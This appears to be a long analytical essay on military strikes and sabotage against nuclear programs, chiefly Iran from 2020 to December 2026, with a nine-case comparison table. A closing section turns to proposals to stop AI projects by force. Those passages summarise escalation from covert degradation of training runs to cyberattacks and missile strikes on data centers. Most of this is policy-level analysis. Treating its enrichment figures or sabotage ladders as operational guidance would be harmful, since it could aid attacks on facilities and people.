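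On 27 November 2020 gunfire killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh on a road east of Tehran. He had led Iran's secret weapons work until 2003, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had singled him out by name in 2018. Within days parliament passed a law ordering the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent again and to restrict inspections unless sanctions were lifted. The bill predated the killing, and President Hassan Rouhani's government had opposed it, but the killing probably made it harder to stop.

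Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021. On 15 February it told the IAEA that it would end the extra transparency measures of the 2015 agreement on 23 February (IAEA 2021). These included the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places, and the use of modern monitoring equipment. Inspectors kept their ordinary access to declared nuclear sites, but they could no longer track where Iran was making new centrifuge parts.

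On 11 April 2021, an explosion cut the power to the underground halls at Natanz. Albright told The Intercept (2021) that he thought the real target was the centrifuges, since electricity is easy to restore. Operators have to slow the rotors gradually, and if the main supply and the backup fail together, the machines vibrate and can break apart. Intelligence officials told The New York Times that it could take nine months to restore production.

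Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, a level it had never reached, and Rouhani presented this as an answer to the attack. Production began on 16 April in the small above-ground plant. Uranium enriched to 60 percent needs very little further enrichment to become weapon-grade.

The attack was probably not the only reason Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had said in February that the country might go to that level if it needed to. American and Iranian diplomats had just begun indirect talks in Vienna on reviving the agreement, and a stock of 60 percent uranium would give Iran something to bargain with. Iran might have taken the step later in 2021 without the attack. But the timing and Rouhani's explanation make it hard to argue that the attack had no influence. If it brought the decision forward by even a few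 months, Iran had that much longer to build up the material, which required only a few cascades of newer centrifuges.

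## The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

By June 2025, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a level it had begun producing four years earlier. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, this is enough for ten nuclear weapons by an IAEA yardstick, if Iran enriches it further. The DIA had estimated in May that Iran would probably need less than a week to make enough weapon-grade uranium for a first bomb. American agencies still believed Iran was not building one, but Netanyahu said it had started to.

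On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that morning, two days before Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet in Oman.

### Twelve days of bombing

Israeli aircraft destroyed the small above-ground plant at Natanz where Iran had first enriched uranium to 60 percent, along with the power supply for the underground halls. They also damaged a laboratory and several conversion plants at Isfahan. An Israeli ambassador said Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. One was Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived the attack by motorcyclists in 2010.

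Israel had no bomb that could reach Fordow, an enrichment plant near the city of Qom that lies an estimated 80 to 90 metres inside a mountain. The United States had the GBU-57, which weighs about 13.6 tonnes. It is usually estimated to penetrate about 60 metres of earth before exploding, but less in hard rock, so American planners meant to drop several down the same holes. On 22 June, seven B-2 bombers dropped 12 of these bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the crews aimed six at each of two ventilation shafts at Fordow. At each shaft, the first bomb was meant to break a concrete cap and the next four to fall down the open shaft, with the sixth in reserve.

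An American submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan, hitting surface buildings and tunnel entrances. CNN reported that Caine told senators the tunnels there were too deep for the GBU-57.

Satellite pictures show the holes at Fordow, but IAEA inspectors have not seen the centrifuge hall since the strikes. Grossi expected very significant damage because spinning centrifuges cannot withstand strong vibration. The losses at Isfahan may matter as much, because Iran could convert enriched uranium there from the gas that centrifuges produce into the metal used in a bomb's core. However, Iran might need only a small replacement workshop to make enough metal for a few bombs.

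### Estimates from a few months to many years

Within hours President Trump announced that the enrichment plants were "completely and totally obliterated". Two days later CNN and The New York Times reported on a leaked early assessment by the DIA, which was much less favourable. Others soon gave their own figures:

| Date in 2025 | Who gave the estimate | Length of the setback | What it refers to |
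|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | DIA, early assessment with low confidence | a few months | the program as a whole |
| 24 June | Institute for Science and International Security | "a long time" | regaining the earlier enrichment capacity |
| 25 June | John Ratcliffe, CIA director | years | rebuilding several key facilities |
| 25 June | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | many years | the ability to develop nuclear weapons |
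| 29 June | Rafael Grossi, IAEA | months, or less | getting a few cascades to enrich again |
| 2 July | Sean Parnell, Pentagon spokesman | one to two years, probably closer to two | the program as a whole |

Grossi's and Ratcliffe's estimates may both be right, because Iran could restart a few cascades within months and still need years to rebuild plants that had held roughly 20,000 centrifuges. The DIA's and the Pentagon's estimates contradict each other. The Israeli commission added that the setback could last indefinitely if Iran did not regain access to its nuclear material, and nobody outside Iran has been able to check whether it has.

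As with Stuxnet, none of the figures measures how much later Iran would get a bomb because of the attack, since American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had not decided to build one. The strikes did lengthen the time Iran would need after such a decision, but perhaps by less than the damage suggests. Before the strikes, Iran could have produced weapon-grade uranium in less than a week, so the slowest remaining step was probably making the bomb itself. If designing and building it would take 12 months, and Iran could restore enough enrichment in eight, the strikes on the enrichment plants would cause no delay. In that case, killing weapons scientists could have delayed Iran more than bombing Fordow did.

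The estimates were also politically sensitive. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the head of the DIA, Jeffrey Kruse, and officials spoke of a loss of confidence. Whatever the motive, the dismissal gave later analysts reason to hesitate before contradicting the president, much as Pillar described in 2002.

Iranian officials said that damage at Natanz and Fordow had stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, which describes the situation five months after the strikes. If that was true, either the shortest estimates were too low or Iran chose not to restart while it expected another attack.

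### What survived or disappeared

On the first day of the bombing, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear material. The agency and Western governments believe most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent is intact. Much of it had been in the tunnels at Isfahan, and Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stock had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

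Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work needed to reach weapon-grade. One cascade of about 170 of Iran's newer centrifuges, working as designed, could do the remaining enrichment for a first bomb in roughly a month. Iran could therefore have lost 99 percent of its 20,000 centrifuges and still had enough to make the uranium for a bomb.

Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it has left. Since February 2021, inspectors have not seen the workshops that make centrifuge parts, so they had no reliable count even before the war. Israel believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels near Natanz in the autumn of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). Iran began digging these tunnels, at a site outsiders call Pickaxe Mountain,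 after saboteurs wrecked its centrifuge assembly building in 2020.

The Israeli claim is hard to assess because it comes from a government that favours further strikes, and no inspector has been inside the site. Satellite pictures support the idea that the site is important to Iran. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more building work there in 2026 than at any earlier time. But pictures of roads and tunnel entrances do not show whether the mountain contains centrifuges, workshops or empty halls.

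Even less is known about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Diplomats think it is in the tunnel complex there, but a senior diplomat quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) said its whereabouts and status were unknown. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the plant had been attacked, but did not say whether it had held any uranium. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that the agency offered to examine the design at an office in Tehran if the site was inaccessible. In November the agency still had not seen the plant or the design.

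Iran also kept most of its expertise. It had run centrifuges for almost two decades, and thousands of people knew how to build or operate them. The deaths of 14 scientists may have hurt weapons design more than enrichment, but the damage depends on whom they had trained and what they had written down.

### Losing continuity of knowledge

IAEA inspectors measure a container of uranium once, seal it, and then track it with cameras and records. As long as the seals and records match, the old measurement still holds, so inspectors don't have to weigh all of a country's uranium at every visit. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. When inspectors lose it, they have to find and measure everything again, and they must rely on the country to explain anything that is missing.

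In Iran this would be difficult even with full cooperation. Before the war, inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 percent, and the IAEA estimated the remaining 8 kilograms from production records. If inspectors eventually find 400 kilograms, Iran might truthfully say that the other 41 leaked out of broken cylinders or lie under collapsed rock. But 42 kilograms of this material contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is the IAEA's significant quantity, so a gap of less than a tenth of the stock could be enough for a bomb.

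As of its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the agency had been unable to check for 17 months, although it aims to detect a loss of that size within one month.

This also undermines any claim about how much time the strikes gained. Iran may be years from weapons material if its uranium is trapped and its centrifuges are destroyed, or weeks away if it has recovered a few cylinders of uranium and installed one cascade in a tunnel. The known damage at Natanz and Fordow is consistent with both, so an analyst estimating the delay has to choose between them without a measurement of either the uranium or the centrifuges.

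### The second campaign

Inspections in Iran broke down over several months after the bombing in June 2025. The IAEA withdrew its staff for safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in late August, and in September Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on procedures for going back to the other sites. UN sanctions also came back into force that month. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against Iran.

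Even so, by 27 February 2026 inspectors had visited all but one of the 13 declared facilities that the bombing had not hit. The exception was a power plant in the early stages of construction. They had not visited any of the bombed sites, and satellite images showed vehicles coming and going around the Isfahan tunnels. Grossi attended American-Iranian talks in Geneva on 26 February, and technical talks were to follow in Vienna the next week.

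The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. This time the bombing lasted for weeks, and Iran's response widened the war, with drone strikes that hit cloud data centers among other targets. The IAEA identified damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz and to a structure 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, and severe damage at the Khondab heavy water plant. Iran could have used heavy water to make plutonium in the reactor next door, but that reactor was unfinished and aircraft had already hit it in 2025.

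The agency's list of known damage is short partly because the main enrichment plants were already in ruins. Its June report made no major changes to its assessment, as The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026) noted. The lack of change is weak evidence that the second campaign achieved nothing, because inspectors could not see the sites and satellite images don't show the inside of tunnels. But it does mean that nobody has independently confirmed a further delay.

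The effect on inspections is clearer. The second campaign, or Iran's reaction to it, ended some of the access that the IAEA had kept after the first. After 28 February Iran let inspectors into Bushehr and nowhere else. In December 2025 they could still confirm that nobody was separating plutonium at two facilities in Tehran, but by June 2026 they no longer could.

### A memorandum that lasted three weeks

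Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026 that set out 14 principles for ending the war. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the IAEA's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes the memorandum's terms for enriched uranium. A final agreement was to settle what would happen to the stock, and one method was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Diluting uranium to a low enrichment undoes most of the work of enriching it.

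The two sides disagreed almost immediately about inspections. Grossi said they would go ahead, while Tehran said they would have to wait for the final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. The United States resumed its naval blockade of Iranian ports on 13 July, having suspended it the day after the signing.

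On 9 September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran still did not let inspectors return.

### The position at the start of December 2026

In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared nuclear material. The agency has not found that Iran is making a weapon. Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026) quotes Grossi as telling reporters on 18 November that the agency could not say where the material was or what had happened to it. He also said that Tehran now tied inspections to a wider political agreement.

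The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board the next day that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning, and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran, China and Russia had said in a joint statement the day before that the fighting had to end before inspections could resume, and that Iran needed credible guarantees against another attack. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, also demanded that the IAEA condemn the strikes.

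Iran's mission in Vienna has argued that attackers could use information inspectors gather to choose targets. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in the Jewish Press, replies that openness is the best protection against attack. The events of June 2025 count against that view, since Natanz and Fordow were both under inspection when they were bombed. The editorial is right, though, that the NPT does not let a member suspend inspections over such a grievance.

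Meanwhile, the Institute for Science and International Security identified a large underground site near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, where construction had started in December 2025. In *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026), an analyst said it could be a missile base, and the institute would not rule out a nuclear use. Inspectors are shut out, so outsiders can only guess at the site's purpose, as they had to in Iraq after 1998. The Pentagon has been testing bombs that may penetrate deeper than the GBU-57, according to *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (Al-Monitor, 2026).

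Diplomacy had stalled as well. On 9 November CNN described quiet negotiations, but on 1 December Trump said the United States was no longer looking for an agreement "in any way, shape or form". Qatar, one of the mediators, said contacts were continuing, as International Business Times UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* reports. On 4 December Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to strike again once it had a new government. Iran was still refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, until the United States met seven conditions, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

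### Whether force has kept Iran from a bomb

Supporters of the strikes can point out that Iran has no known bomb and no known working enrichment plant. Before June 2025, it could have made weapon-grade uranium within days at its existing plants. Now it would have to dig out its uranium and install centrifuges somewhere without Israeli intelligence noticing. Each new attack also makes the threat of another more credible, so a cautious leadership might leave the uranium where it is. On this view, a delay of a year or two is worthwhile because the attackers can cause another by striking again.

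Iran had no bomb before the strikes either, which weakens this argument. If American intelligence was right that Iran's leaders had not decided to build one, the country would probably still have had none 18 months later without the strikes. The plan to strike again whenever necessary also requires the attackers to know where to aim, and they know less about that than they did in June 2025.

Critics hold that the strikes ended inspections and gave Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb. The loss of access is well documented, but the bombing was not its only cause. Iran had been restricting inspectors since 2021, and it abandoned the Cairo agreement after a diplomatic defeat. It may also be withholding access so that it can trade it for sanctions relief. There is less evidence that the strikes made Iran want a bomb more. Eslami says that Iran built underground because of American and Israeli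 threats, but that doesn't show a decision to build weapons. Araghchi has called giving up the enriched uranium a "red line", but Iran was also unwilling to give up enrichment before the war, and it has stayed in the NPT.

The two arguments are partly compatible, because Iran may have less of the equipment it needs for a bomb than it did in June 2025 but be more inclined to build one. The supporters' case is stronger than the critics' on industrial capacity but weaker on what outsiders can know. It is still unclear whether the strikes have delayed a bomb.

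A full count of the uranium would help most. If inspectors found nearly all of it in the Isfahan tunnels, in cylinders with their old seals intact, that would probably mean Iran had not tried to use it. A shortfall would be harder to interpret because of the damage. Inspectors would then need to trace the centrifuges made since 2021 and take samples at Pickaxe Mountain and any other suspect site. Particles of highly enriched uranium at those sites would point to secret work.

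To measure the delay, historians would also need to know what Iran's leaders intended before the strikes began. If they had ordered a weapon before June 2025 and the work then stopped or slowed, that would support the attackers' case. A first order given after the strikes would suggest that Iran had followed the same course as Iraq after Osirak. Much of the evidence about Iraq's intentions emerged only after its regime fell.

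## How often attacks delayed or accelerated programs

The arguments over Iran and Osirak are similar, and a single case cannot settle either, so some political scientists have tried to list every attack on a nuclear program and compare the results. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps started their list after Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007. They published one study of when states attack and another of what the attacks achieve.

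### When states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found statistically that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged.

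For violent conflict, Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but its size is not. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 by rerunning the original code on the original data, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the dataset includes the right cases.

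Later events give the finding a little support. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missile and air strikes in April and October 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025.

Fuhrmann and Kreps reported less convincingly, in a 2009 discussion paper with the same title, that neither the prospect of retaliation nor foreign condemnation deterred attackers. But Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes several governments that held back for these reasons. The United States decided against bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 partly because of the military risks, and Indian officials who considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta feared international condemnation. With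 so few attacks to study, a statistical model can easily miss a deterrent that mattered in particular cases.

### What the attacks achieved

Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* assesses whether each of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's ability to build a nuclear bomb. It concludes that the peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective because the bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

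The peacetime result rests on only two raids, Osirak and al-Kibar. Anyone who accepts Reiter's view of Osirak is left with one.

Reiter's own survey, *Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (2006), is broader and more pessimistic. It includes chemical and biological programs and covers cases from the Second World War to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Reiter used no statistics, but judged case by case whether the attack had substantially delayed the spread of such weapons. He found that limited strikes were generally ineffective. Some hit programs that were not close to a weapon, and some hit the wrong target, such as the factory in Sudan that American missiles struck in 1998, which probably had nothing to do with chemical weapons. Others failed because the country attacked had expected a strike and had spread out or hidden its facilities.

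He thought invasions that overthrow a government could work, but would be very expensive and kill many people. By 2005 Congress had appropriated $207.5 billion for the war in Iraq, and by mid-January 2006 the war had killed 2,205 American service members.

Reiter prefers diplomacy and cites a count of 21 states that had given up nuclear weapons or the ambition to have them since 1945. The comparison overstates the advantage of diplomacy, because many of those states had weaker reasons to want a bomb than Iraq or Iran did, and because governments tend to consider bombing only after persuasion has failed.

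The studies also disagree about individual attacks. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah, a plant near Baghdad connected with electromagnetic enrichment. Fuhrmann writes that the strike significantly curtailed Iraq's enrichment work, but Reiter says the program was dormant by then. Both could be right if the missiles wrecked useful equipment that nobody was using. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991, so the strike probably did not delay a bomb.

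Both Fuhrmann and Kreps studies cover periods that end before Stuxnet's discovery and the bombing of Iran. *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), a more recent comparison from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, describes all three programs as incapacitated. That description is hard to reconcile with Iraq's decade of secret work after 1981.

### The heavy water plant at Vemork

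The earliest attacks in these studies hit the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork, in German-occupied Norway. The plant was German physicists' only source of heavy water, which they planned to use to slow the neutrons in a reactor. A working reactor could have given Germany plutonium.

In November 1942 British commandos set out for the plant in gliders, which crashed on the way. Norwegian saboteurs broke into the plant the following February and blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water, but the Germans repaired them within months. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs, which by Fuhrmann's account set production back a few months. The Germans then tried to move the remaining heavy water and related equipment to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them across Lake Tinn, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegian civilians.

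The attacks destroyed much of Germany's heavy water but probably did not prevent a German bomb. Reiter argues that scientific and other errors would have kept the Germans from coming close to one in the time they had. The German army had already given up control of the research in 1942, when it saw little chance of a weapon in time for the war. A last reactor experiment in early 1945 failed to sustain a chain reaction, partly because it had too little heavy water, so the attacks may well have delayed a first German reactor. But even with a working reactor, the physicists would still have needed to run it for months, separate the plutonium and design a bomb.

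The Allies didn't know any of this when they attacked. They feared Germany was ahead of them, so the raids were sensible, even if they made little difference to the outcome.

### Nine cases compared

The table lists Vemork alongside the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran. It also includes Iraq's air raids on Bushehr, an unfinished Iranian power station. The raids began in March 1984, and Fuhrmann describes them as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry. West German engineers had started the station, but West Germany later declined to finish it, and Russia did so instead.

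Delays refer to the first usable bomb unless the cell names something else.

| Case | Means of attack | Estimated delay | Effort afterwards | Visibility afterwards | Did the program resume? | Confidence in this reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vemork, 1942–44 | Commandos, bombers, a sunken ferry | Months of heavy water output; probably none for a bomb | Continued on a small scale | Poor before and after | Yes, until 1945 | Fairly high |
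| Osirak, 1981 | Air strike | Negative to 15 years | Rose | Fell | Yes, in secret | Low |
| Bushehr, 1984–88 | Air raids | Years for the power station; little or none for a bomb | Iran looked for other suppliers | Little changed | Yes, with Russian help | Medium |
| Iraq, 1991 | Air campaign | Little from the bombing alone | Collapsed under inspections and sanctions | Rose | No | High |
| Iraq, 1993 and 1998 | Cruise missiles and aircraft | None for a bomb | No active program | Fell after 1998 | No | High |
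| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Air strike | None to indefinite | Apparently ended | Poor until 2024 | No known restart | Medium |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Malicious software | None to 2 years | Enrichment rose to almost 20 percent | Little changed | It never stopped | Medium |
| Natanz and Fakhrizadeh, 2020–21 | Explosions and a killing | Negative to several months | Enrichment rose to 60 percent | Fell | Yes | Low |
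| Iran, 2025–26 | Air and missile strikes | Negative to many years | Unknown | Fell sharply | Unknown | Low |

Some of these ranges combine several estimates. For Osirak, the BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* quotes a Wilson Center figure of "some three to four years", well below Barak's 15 years. For the 2025 strikes on Iran, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) reported early intelligence estimates of a delay of several months to, at best, a few years.

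The strike on al-Kibar is the only attack that probably delayed a bomb by at least a year. Five rows show little or no delay: Vemork, Bushehr, the two rows for Iraq in the 1990s, and Stuxnet. The other three are undecided: Osirak, the sabotage of 2020–21, and the bombing of Iran since 2025.

Deciding every disputed case in the attackers' favour raises the number of delays from one to five, adding Osirak, Iraq in 1991, Stuxnet and the recent strikes on Iran. This requires crediting the 1991 bombing with the inspections that followed the war, and assuming that Iran would otherwise have tried to build a bomb both around 2010 and after June 2025.

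A sceptic could count no delays and treat the three undecided cases as accelerations. Syria might not have had a working reprocessing plant before its civil war, in which case the raid on al-Kibar delayed nothing. The nine cases therefore include between zero and five delays and between zero and three accelerations, a range that can support the claim that such attacks usually work or that they never do.

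Changes in visibility are easier to count, because nobody has to guess what would have happened without the attack. Outsiders could see less of the program after four of the nine cases. They could see more after only one, the 1991 war, when the UN imposed inspections on a defeated Iraq. Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2021 were already in dispute with inspectors, so the attacks were not the only cause of those losses.

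### Why the count proves little

The nine rows cover only four countries, with four rows for Iran and three for Iraq, and they are not independent. Iraq hid its program because of the 1981 strike on Osirak, which helps explain why the 1991 bombing missed so much of it. Other governments learned from Osirak too. Reiter reports that as early as 1993 the US Air Force opposed strikes on North Korea because it might not know where important parts of the program were. The average effect of past attacks will therefore tend to overstate what the same attack would achieve against a target that has studied them.

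Estimates of when a program would have finished without an attack are also very uncertain. Reiter notes that in July 1949 the CIA expected no Soviet bomb before the middle of 1951, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Most of the delays claimed for these attacks are no longer than that error of about two years. Estimates for Iraq and Syria can't be checked against a real completion date, because neither program finished.

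Attackers also choose their targets. Fuhrmann lists states that others seriously considered attacking before they were known to have the bomb, but did not attack. In the 1960s American officials discussed using Taiwanese saboteurs or tactical nuclear weapons against China. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967. The Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African plant in the 1970s, and in the 1980s India and Pakistan each considered striking the other. The United States considered bombing North Korea in 1994.

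All six of those targets ended up with nuclear weapons, although South Africa later dismantled its own. None of the four countries whose programs were actually attacked has built a nuclear weapon. On its face, this is the best statistical argument for bombing, though supporters of the strikes rarely make it.

But the programs that were attacked are a poor comparison for those that were not. China was too large to attack easily, North Korea could have devastated Seoul, and an Indian raid on Kahuta might have started a war with Pakistan. A state that can deter an attack in this way often also has the money, engineers and political will to finish a bomb. Attackers have tended to choose weaker states with easier targets, whose programs were less likely to succeed anyway. The success of unattacked programs is therefore weak evidence of what a strike would have done to China's.

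There is also a bias in the other direction, because governments attack the programs they fear most, and a state with bitter enemies has strong reasons to continue. In a cross-national study, Sobek, Foster and Robison found that nuclear weapons programs are associated with the onset of armed disputes, since opponents have an incentive to use force before the program is complete. If a state speeds up its program after an attack, the conflict that led to the attack may also have caused the acceleration. It is unclear which bias is larger.

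War and economic pressure make the effect of an attack even harder to measure. Iraq was fighting Iran when Israel bombed Osirak, and the cost of that war held back the secret program that followed. The 1991 bombing of Iraq came with a defeat on the ground and a blockade. Syria's civil war began less than four years after the raid on al-Kibar. In each case something other than the attack also slowed the program, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the attack's effect.

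The lists also leave out any state that never started a program because it expected to be bombed. If the Osirak strike deterred even one government from trying, that would be a larger success than anything in the table, but decisions not to act leave few records for historians to use as evidence. Some supporters of the Iraq war point to Libya, which gave up its nuclear program in December 2003, nine months after the invasion. Reiter attributes Libya's decision largely to international pressure. The threat of force may have been part of that pressure, but Libya had also been negotiating for years to get sanctions lifted.

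### What the clearer successes had in common

Al-Kibar and the disarmament of Iraq after 1991 are the two cases in which a program stopped after an attack and did not resume. These cases suggest three conditions that help an attacker, and Osirak shows what can happen when one is missing.

At al-Kibar, most of the program depended on one building that Syria could not easily replace. Fuhrmann makes the same point about Osirak, and contrasts both with Iran, where he listed six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy. The number of sites matters less than whether they can replace one another. If a program has a single conversion plant, destroying it can halt every later step. But if it has four interchangeable enrichment plants, and an attacker has an 80 percent chance of finding and destroying each, the chance of destroying all four is about 41 percent.

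The heavy-water plant at Vemork was also a bottleneck, and the Allies attacked it until Germany abandoned the site. But the German nuclear program was not on course to produce a bomb, so there was little for the attacks to delay. Choosing the right target is therefore not enough to cause a long delay.

Dependence on a foreign supplier also helps the attacker, because the target may be unable to rebuild alone. Syria seems to have needed North Korea to build its reactor. France declined to rebuild Osirak, though only after years of talks, and Fuhrmann and Kreps count this refusal as an indirect benefit of the raid. They warned in 2012 that Iran relied less on foreign help and had the people to rebuild fairly quickly. Iran had already replaced about 1,000 broken centrifuges after Stuxnet, which supports their point.

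The third condition is continued pressure after the attack. Iraq lost its reactor in 1981 and never got a replacement from France, but by 1990 it had a large secret program. It could build one because inspectors saw only its declared sites and foreign companies were willing to sell it equipment. Bombing in the 1991 war missed most of the program, but the inspections and sanctions that followed ended it. Syria is a partial exception, since it faced little pressure from inspectors between 2008 and 2011 and still apparently did not rebuild.

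## Proposals to stop AI projects by force, 2023 to 2026

On 29 March 2023, Time magazine published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that building an AI much smarter than people, with anything like current methods, would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of AI chips, cap the compute allowed for any training run, and lower the cap as algorithms improved, with no exemption for militaries. If a country outside such an agreement built a cluster, he wrote, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

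Some readers took this as a call for violence against AI companies. Yudkowsky replied that he meant force used by governments to uphold a treaty, not attacks by individuals.

He argued from the stakes rather than from the record of strikes on nuclear programs. In his view, if a training run would kill everyone, stopping it is worth almost any war. But high stakes are not evidence that a strike would stop it. If Iraq's response to the Osirak raid is any guide, the target might start again in secret.

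### The treaty drafts of 2025

MIRI researchers turned the idea into draft treaties in 2025. Their November version would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, far below what frontier models use, and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about five years to reach the training limit, so the monitoring threshold leaves a wide margin for better algorithms. Because that many chips fit in two servers, inspectors would also have to look for very small sites.

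Under these drafts, members would first try measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, they could use cyberattacks to sabotage a forbidden project or destroy its hardware, whether or not the offending country had signed.

Iraq after 1991 is the closest nuclear precedent for such a regime. Inspectors backed by sanctions and the threat of bombing ended its weapons program, but Iraq had just lost a war. Syria had not been defeated when it broke its safeguards obligations, and the UN Security Council took no action after the IAEA's board referred the case to it in 2011. A treaty binding the United States and China would also have to work without a victor to impose it.

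### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that each great power let the others know it will sabotage any project aimed at AI dominance. Hendrycks was the director of the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of a large AI data company. Their arrangement needs no treaty to begin, and they call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). They think this is already roughly the situation, and that governments only need to recognise it and keep it stable.

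*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), dismisses a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and no country could check that the others were complying. MIRI's drafts are meant to answer both objections with inspections and force, so the two proposals are closer than their labels suggest. The main difference is that MIRI wants a common rule first, while MAIM lets each power judge its rivals' projects for itself.

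Hendrycks and his co-authors describe how a threatened state would escalate in steps. It would begin by spying on developers' messages and devices, then secretly degrade training runs or make chips fail more often. It would then move to open cyberattacks on data centers and their power plants, followed by missile strikes. Finally, it would attack many data centers or threaten targets unrelated to AI. They consider missile strikes probably unnecessary.

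For the threat of sabotage to deter anyone, rivals must fear an AI project enough to act, notice it in time, be able to sabotage it, and persuade its owner to hold back.

### Would rivals fear it enough?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, is a threat whether or not the rival controls it. If the rival keeps control, it might invent weapons that make everyone else's nuclear deterrent ineffective, for instance by locating their submarines. If the rival loses control, the AI endangers all countries.

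"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that the danger will come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. Its example is an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), doubted that one country could get far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. If progress ran at ten times the normal speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. This argument holds only if the speed-up is real and the follower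 cannot steal the leader's models or start its own recursion soon afterwards.

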